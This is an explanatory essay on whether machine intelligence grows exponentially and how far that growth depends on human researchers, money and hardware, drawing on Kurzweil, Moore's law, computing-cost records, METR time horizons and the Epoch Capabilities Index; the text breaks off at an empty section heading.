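# Exponential growth in machine intelligence and its dependence on human input

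## What is claimed, and what would count as human input

Exponential growth in machine intelligence is the idea that machines' abilities increase by the same percentage in every equal period, and so double at a steady interval. People often add a second idea, that this growth can continue without human input because machines will take over the work of improving machines. The two ideas have separate histories and need separate evidence.

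The best-known version is the "law of accelerating returns", which the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil set out in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) around. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage of an evolutionary process, in which he includes technology, produces the tools for making the next stage, so the next stage comes sooner. Any single technique, such as shrinking transistors, improves quickly and levels off when it exhausts its potential, but then another takes over, and the technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil also describes a second feedback, in which people devote more resources to improving computing as it gets cheaper, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself.

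He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles about every ten years, a figure he repeated in a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised. He concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Counting each decade at the pace reached by its end, with ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, gives 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. This difference matters less than the lack of an agreed measure for a "year of progress" across all technology.

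Kurzweil calls the predicted outcome the Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided human brains to follow. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical retelling, reports that he expects an AI able to do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines by 2045. It also traces the word "singularity" to mathematical functions that go to infinity. Kurzweil's essay is more careful on this point, saying that growth rates stay finite and only look infinite from where people now stand. He lists human ingenuity among the things that keep innovation going, and he expects the resulting civilisation to remain human in a broad sense of the word.

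Both ideas have forerunners in 1965. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reported that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was 50 and had been roughly doubling each year. He saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. His article is about the economics of manufacturing, not intelligence. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made an argument about intelligence without giving a growth curve. He had sketched it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, and allowed that machine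 intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. His 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". The economist Tom Cunningham reprints the passage in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

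### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it has a fixed doubling time. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time. Kurzweil's "double exponential" is one example. Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme case, in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, or the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. It is steepest at its inflection point, at half the ceiling. The rules in this table are arbitrary, and every row starts at 1.

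| Growth | Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | double each period | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential | double, then triple, then quadruple, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 ÷ (6 − period) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no value |
| Logistic | nearly double at first, with a ceiling of 32 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 21.6 |

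The hyperbolic row is the lowest in the table up to period 4, equals the linear row at period 5, and has no value at period 6. The logistic row stays within 10% of the exponential row for two periods, a gap that modest measurement error would hide, but ends at a third of it. So a short stretch of data can make growth look slower or faster than it will turn out to be. No physical quantity reaches infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite systems typically slow hyperbolic growth long before the critical date, producing an S-shaped curve.

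Charts of technological growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every d years has the value x₀ · 2^(t/d) after t years. Its logarithm is log x₀ + t · (log 2)/d, which rises by the same amount every year, so the plot is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Superexponential growth curves upward on such a chart, and logistic growth levels off.

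In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he made his forecast by taking the single transistor of 1959 as his starting point, finding that later chips fell close to a straight line, and extending the line. Sixteen annual doublings from one component give 65,536, roughly the 65,000 he forecast for 1975. A straight line on a logarithmic scale shows that the percentage growth rate held steady over the years plotted. It doesn't explain why the rate was steady, so it gives no reason to expect the line to continue once the causes change.

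### What is supposed to be growing

"Technological intelligence" can mean computing power, performance on tasks, or general intelligence, and arguments for exponential growth often switch from one meaning to another.

Computing power is the easiest to measure because it has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation. One can count the operations that a fixed sum of money buys (price-performance) or that go into training a model (training compute). Kurzweil's most precise forecasts are about computing power. He credited the brain with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, multiplied these to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" because the software has to exist as well. The Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk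 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more weight on software. Its researchers suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and that Moore's law alone would not solve.

Tests record performance on tasks, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly or the length of job it can finish. People choose both the tasks and the scale. More computing power generally improves performance, but the two need not grow in the same way. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds one point to a score. If compute doubles every year, the score rises by one point a year, so exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the score. Genewein and colleagues regard anything from linear to exponential growth in capability as compatible with continued exponential growth in compute. Some capabilities can also improve more than others.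 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work requires, and allow that narrow capabilities might improve rapidly without the broad ones doing so.

Good and Kurzweil were ultimately writing about general intelligence, the ability to cope with problems of almost any kind, which has no agreed unit. Good's definition describes a threshold that a machine either passes or does not, so it gives no quantity that could double. Kurzweil writes of machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence, but he supports such numbers with counts of operations per second. A long record of computing power therefore cannot establish that intelligence doubles, and a record of test results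 is evidence only about the tasks tested and sufficiently similar ones.

### What people put in

The second half of the claim is that the growth does not depend on people. People contribute to the growth in at least three ways, and a machine might do without one contribution while still needing the others.

Human researchers design the systems. In Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, someone has to invent the next technique before progress with the current one levels off, and so far people have done this. Moore wrote in 1965 that no fundamental obstacle prevented better manufacturing yields and that only "the engineering effort" was missing. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum, the forecast then became a self-fulfilling prophecy and one of the driving principles of the semiconductor industry. To that extent, the exponential trend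 reflects engineers' work to meet the forecast.

People also write the text and code that language models first learn from, and decide what counts as a good answer or a problem worth solving. This input can shrink without disappearing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose.

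Human input could also include the money and labour behind chips, data centres and electricity. An AI system that wrote all of its own code would still run on hardware from factories that people finance, build and staff. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings. This condition may be too strict, since a system could improve a good deal on fixed hardware, but it identifies inputs that a definition confined to software leaves out.

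A trend can be exponential because these inputs grow exponentially. For example, a laboratory of 100 researchers might need two years, or 200 researcher-years, to double the efficiency of a program, with each further doubling taking twice as much work as the one before. If the laboratory employs 200 people for the next two years and 400 for the two after that, efficiency keeps doubling every two years. If it stays at 100 people, the next doubling takes four years and the one after it eight. The data from the first two years are the same in both cases. A similar pattern seems to be common. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady growth has required ever more research effort.

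Money is also a human input. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, into three yearly factors: about 1.5 for hardware that does more per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If investment stayed at its present level, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from about three and a half months to five and a half. That would still be fast exponential growth. But researchers and engineers produced the other two factors as well, and the calculation doesn't show whether those factors would hold up with a research workforce of constant size.

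### Recursive self-improvement

Growth that machines would carry on by themselves is usually called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising, and plausibly coining, the term as an extension of Good's argument. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, some only to feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development.

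Genewein and colleagues lean towards a loose definition of recursive self-improvement. They include AI that curates or creates better training data for the next generation of models, and think this is plausibly happening already. Anthropic is stricter and reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, adding that "we are not there yet". According to Cunningham's survey, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires that the gains from repeated optimisation strengthen the system's capacity to make later gains. A program that tunes a model a thousand times without getting better at tuning would not qualify.

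Even the "self" is unsettled, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It could be a single model, a model with the software tools around it, or an entire company with its staff and data centres. If it is a company, then many companies have been improving themselves recursively for a long time.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating autonomy, or whether people still take part in the work, with acceleration, or whether progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues drop the disputed term for technical purposes and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs do not grow. Full automation would not guarantee it. Machines could do all the research and still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, which is why Good's "unquestionably"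 does not follow from his premises. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose its direction. Their model also poses a problem for the claim in its plainest form, because with outside inputs held fixed, growth is exactly exponential only at the precise boundary between fizzling out and accelerating.

Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends on the definition. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI systems were automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. This level of automation counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition but not under Anthropic's.

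## A century of data on computing power

The longest record of computing power is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). The Yale economist William Nordhaus collected the prices and performance of 253 devices, from pencil and paper through mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of hand calculation at 1, which is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

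No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus combined several. For the earliest machines he used the time an addition took, and counted multiplication as repeated addition if a machine couldn't multiply. For computers from around the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory, word length and the time needed to move data in and out. For later ones he used standard test programs for tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and simulating fluids. He calculated cost by converting each machine's price into a yearly charge, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs.

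Errors could build up in a chain of tests that spans a factor of a trillion. As a check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct measure, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The two figures agree well, though the check covers only arithmetic.

Nordhaus found that computing in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand, after inflation. Almost all of the fall came after the mid-1940s. In his regression, the cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945. The best-fitting date for the break in the trend is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. After 1945, performance grew by 57% a year (a logarithmic rate of 45%), doubling about every year and a half. The early data are poor. Nordhaus trusted the prices and speeds of only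 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same machine differed by as much as a factor of three. But an error of that size couldn't produce the break, because the later gains were many billionfold.

Growth was also uneven after 1945. Nordhaus's estimates imply a doubling time of 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985 and about 11 months from 1985 to 1995.

A single doubling time for this record depends heavily on the starting point. The median machine of the 1940s cost $25.70 per million units of computing power, in 2006 dollars, and the median machine of 2000–2006 cost $1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰. The cost fell by a factor of 188 billion, or 37.4 halvings. The midpoints of the two periods are 58 years apart, so the cost halved every 1.55 years on average. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points and the same end.

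| Starting point | Cost per million units (2006 dollars) | Halvings by 2003 | Doubling time of price-performance (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation, 1850 | 458 | 41.6 | 3.68 |
| Machines of 1900–1939 | 91.60 | 39.3 | 2.11 |
| Machines of the 1940s | 25.70 | 37.4 | 1.55 |
| Machines of the 1970s | 0.000592 | 22.0 | 1.27 |
| Machines of the 1980s | 0.0000473 | 18.4 | 0.98 |

### Kurzweil's chart

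Kurzweil's best-known chart plots the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy over the 20th century. The version in his 2001 essay covers 49 well-known calculators and computers, which form an upward curve on a logarithmic scale rather than a straight line. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This sequence is the main evidence for his idea that a new technology takes over as each old one slows.

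The choice of machines affects the measured trend. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has a newer list. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on how his forecasts have fared, the list contains the all-time leaders in price-performance, from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to a Google AI chip of 2023. Because it includes only record holders, it can only show improvement. It also begins within five years of Nordhaus's break, so it leaves out the decades in which Nordhaus found hardly any progress.

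The two accounts differ for those decades. A doubling every three years would have made computing about 320 times cheaper between 1920 and 1945, but Nordhaus's median costs fell less than fourfold between the machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1940s. Some of the gap may come from comparing the best machines with typical ones, but it is too large to rely on Kurzweil's smooth curve for this period.

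Nordhaus's data give the takeover idea mixed support. The great change of pace came when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. But the fastest decade, which began in 1985, came well into the microprocessor era, and Nordhaus pointed out that three decades of extraordinary gains had come from improving one underlying design. Progress within a technology can therefore speed up as well as slow down. The five technologies also provide only four transitions, a small sample for concluding that a successor will always be ready.

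### Moore's law and its versions

Moore's law is the most familiar part of this record, and people have used the name for several different claims. Moore's original forecast counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but when he slowed the forecast in 1975, he also switched to the most complex chips anyone could make. His Intel colleague David House later gave 18 months as the doubling time for speed. According to Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, people then applied the 18-month figure to transistors per chip in the 1980s, to the power of microprocessors around 1990, and to computing power at a fixed cost later in the 1990s.

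Tuomi argued that Moore's law "never was valid", and that it was popular partly because people could choose which version and which data to use. One example was Moore's own 1975 review. Moore had forecast 65,000 components by that year. He attributed a factor of 640 in the growth since 1959 to chips that were 20 times larger and components packed 32 times more densely, and the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design, for a total of 64,000. But the chip he cited as the newest held 16,384 bits, and he had plotted it at about 32,000 components. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory chip came out in 1979. Tuomi also noted that most of the chips Intel made in 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components that Moore's curve allowed.

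The error in the forecast for 1975 looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. Going from one component to 32,000 in 16 years took 15 doublings instead of 16, so the count doubled about every 13 months instead of the forecast 12. Tuomi's case is stronger against later versions of Moore's law, which relied on the credibility of a component count to support claims about speed and cost. Mollick (2006) likewise found that the glowing praise for the law did not fit its actual performance.

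In a published reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil treated the disagreement as one about the rate, since a quantity that doubles every two or three years is still growing exponentially, as is one that doubles every 18 months. He also regards Moore's law as one part of a much longer trend in price-performance, which could continue even if the law fails. This is a fair defence of rapid growth, but it makes his claim less precise. If the doubling time may change from decade to decade, almost any rising record will fit, and the curve can no longer be used to predict dates.

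Tuomi's economic point is more relevant to human input. He argued that chips improved as they did under unusual conditions, in which supply drove the market and demand seemed unlimited. Because the microprocessor was a general-purpose chip, manufacturers could leave much of the cost of designing complex systems to software developers. The cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years, so the market had to keep growing to pay for new factories. The industry also needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

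### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets the pace of its operations. Clock speeds in personal computers rose from about 5 million cycles per second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. Soon afterwards they reached about 3.5 billion and have stayed near that level.

Heat limited how far engineers could raise clock speeds. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM showed how to shrink transistors while keeping the power used per unit of chip area constant. Reducing a transistor's length and width to about 70% of their previous size halves its area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Smaller transistors also switch faster, which allowed engineers to raise the clock speed with each generation without overheating the chip. But at very small dimensions, current leaks through transistors even when they are off. By the early 2000s this leakage produced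 more heat than Dennard's rule had predicted, and cooling a faster chip would have cost too much.

Engineers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores do twice the work only if the work can be split. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. Many large jobs avoid this limit because they apply the same operation to different pieces of data, so each core can take its own piece. Graphics chips, or GPUs, contain many simple cores for this kind of work, and machine learning turned out to suit them well.

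Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found the effect in standard industry tests. They extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and distinguished the time a processor takes to finish one task from the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Improvement on single tasks slowed around 2005, when clock speeds stalled, but the number of tasks completed in a given time kept growing at about its old rate until around 2015.

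### How the verdict depends on the quantity

Moore's 1965 article already contained two different rates. Besides the yearly doubling of components, he expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every year and a half. Later series differ much more. The first two rows of costs in this table come from Coyle and Hampton, whose rates look small until converted from base-10 logarithms.

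| Quantity | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, general-purpose processors | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
| | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| | 2015–2022 | 21 |
| Computing per dollar, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 1993–2006 | 1.1 |
| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.6 |

The 21-year doubling time is an average of four tests. On one of them, single tasks with decimal numbers, the cost of computing rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of processors that do this well. Without that test, the doubling time is about eight years. Either way, general-purpose processors improved far more slowly than they had at the start of the century.

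GPUs look like the kind of successor that Kurzweil's theory requires, because they kept getting cheaper relative to their performance while general-purpose processors stalled. But the shift to GPUs did not restore the old pace, at least up to 2022. GPUs after 2015 were improving less than half as fast as ordinary processors had between 2000 and 2005. The benefit of the shift also depends on GPUs' share of the world's computing. Coyle and Hampton had no data on use, so they tried several assumptions about that share. The combined doubling time after 2015 was about 16 years if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, and about three and a half years if they made up half.

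Nordhaus took the supercomputer figure from the TOP500 list, on which the leading machine went from 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. The 2006 leader had 131,072 processors. A buyer can speed up a supercomputer by adding processors, so the figure reflects larger purchases as well as better technology. Nordhaus also suspected that builders had tuned their machines to the benchmark used for the ranking.

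### AI chips in the 2020s

The newest data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by the money spent on them. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. With only 12 quarters of data, the uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 66% a year.

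The growth rate changed sharply even within those three years. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, that also averages to a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

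These numbers describe theoretical maximum performance, which software, memory and the connections between chips can reduce considerably in practice. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, so Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

Epoch AI's other series give slower rates for much the same hardware. Rahman's figure for leading chips over a longer period, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), implies a doubling every 2.6 years. The prices in that series include a share of the server as well as the chip. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman found that calculations per unit of energy doubled about every two years, somewhat slower than the 1.6 years in the longer record of ordinary computers.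 According to Epoch AI, raw operations per second have grown by only about 20% a year, with further gains from circuits designed for AI arithmetic and from shorter number formats. A chip that calculates with shorter numbers can do more operations per second, but each one is less precise. AI models that tolerate the imprecision do benefit, but this gain can't continue for long because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

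Kurzweil's forecasts for this decade were too high. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that, by his own later data, $1,000 in 2023 bought only about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ operations per second he had expected. Separate figures from Epoch AI show that at the end of 2025 the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. If price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, it would reach 10¹⁶ around 2038, about 15 years later than he expected.

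The gap is larger for later dates. Kurzweil projected 10²⁶ operations per second per $1,000 by the mid-2040s, and he based his 2045 date for the Singularity on that projection. To reach it from about 10¹⁴ in 2023, the figure would have to double every six or seven months for 22 years. Growth of 49% a year would give somewhat less than 10¹⁸ by 2045, and growth of 30% a year about 3 × 10¹⁶. Even at the faster rate, which would make computing more than 6,000 times cheaper than in 2023, his projection would be more than 100 million times too high.

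## Measurements of what AI systems can do

The abilities of AI systems have to be measured separately from the price of computing. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which a system gets a percentage score. The score cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%, so a system that scores 40% can double its score only once. Scores on any benchmark that AI systems eventually master will therefore follow something like an S-curve, regardless of how the underlying ability is changing.

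Percentages can also make a large gain look small. Going from 98% to 99% removes half of the failures, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth. Once scores approach the maximum, researchers write a harder test, and a score of 30% on it can't be compared with 90% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart full of short lines that nobody can join into a long trend. It adds that language models had passed human scores on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

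Two measures are designed to avoid these problems. METR's time horizon uses human working time as a common scale for easy and hard tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a common scale from benchmark scores.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

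Researchers timed more than 800 attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length.

Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, using software tools that let it run code and see the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark was roughly the score a competent person achieved.

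The next step turns these results into one number per system. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the fall:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h and β are the values that best fit a system's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the system should succeed on 88% of 6-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of 10-hour tasks.

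Finally, they plotted log h against each system's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For leading models released from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster. A system with that horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

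### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table combines some of those results with later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
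| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The values in the first five rows predate a correction METR made in March 2026, and those in the last two rows date from after it. METR's software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Fixing this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

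The doubling time depends on where the series starts and on which tasks are in the suite.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks (days) | Doubling time, enlarged suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The enlarged-suite figure for the longest period includes old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models that METR did not retest. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. If growth were steadily exponential, the doubling time would be about the same in all three periods, so either progress sped up or the test exaggerates recent gains.

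Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement. Still, if two reasonable sets of tasks give such different results, the 89-day figure is quite uncertain, which a straight line through the points doesn't show.

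METR has published no time horizon for several of the newest models. Its more recent review of Anthropic's internal data covers a different measure, Anthropic's own benchmark index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated from benchmark scores, without using the time humans take to complete tasks. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. This technique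 is part of item response theory, which designers of school and university exams use to compare students who have answered different questions.

The comparison is possible because some models take more than one test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a hard test, B scores 20% and model C scores 70%. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula puts B about 2.2 units above A, and C about 2.2 units above B. This places A and C on one scale even though they never took the same test. A long chain of overlapping tests can likewise place GPT-4 on the same scale as models that would get almost everything right on the tests GPT-4 took.

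The index's zero and the size of its unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, without an outside yardstick such as human time, the index can combine many benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret. A score of 150 has meaning only in relation to the scores of other models and benchmarks.

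GPT-4 scores about 126 points on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5 scores 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports that Astra took first place in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1, a Claude model, with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, nearly twice the earlier pace, and by 14 a year between September 2024 and September 2026, so recent growth has been close to linear.

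A single score per model does not show differences between fields. Astra scores 170 points on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 is weaker overall but scores 167 on software engineering.

### One record, two shapes

The same models thus improve linearly on the ECI and exponentially on METR's time horizon. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by about 30 points while the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 719, a factor of 205, or about 7.7 doublings. Each doubling therefore corresponds to roughly 3.9 ECI points, though this is approximate because the GPT-4 horizon comes from before METR's correction and the Opus 4.6 horizon from after it. If the ECI rises by 14 to 15 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 95 to 102 days. That lies between METR's doubling times for the periods since 2024 and since 2023, so the two organisations largely agree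 about how fast AI is improving.

METR and Epoch AI also use nearly the same equation. METR's formula has log h where Epoch AI's has capability. If METR had published the logarithm of the horizon, its chart, like Epoch AI's, would show a straight line on an ordinary axis. The exponential appears when METR converts the logarithm back into minutes, which people find easier to understand.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used chess to make a similar point. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in roughly a straight line for decades, while the computing power available to them grew exponentially. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred times as much. A program that gains the same number of points every year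 is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds against an opponent of constant strength.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures intelligence. Deciding whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Existing measures can usually rank models correctly, but he thinks they can't show how much better one model is than another. If he is right, the claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially is neither true nor false until someone specifies the scale.

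A task that takes a person ten hours is not necessarily ten times as difficult as one that takes an hour. Nguyen and Fithian tested how difficulty rises with human time by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape. They found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are all roughly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results better than METR's on task families that they had left out of the fit.

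This criticism doesn't eliminate the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of general ability on a suitable scale, the points nearly coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability on software tasks quite well but be less accurate about the minutes shown on its axis. The claim that "the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months" holds up better against this criticism than "AI has become twice as capable".

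### Small gains in reliability, long gains in task length

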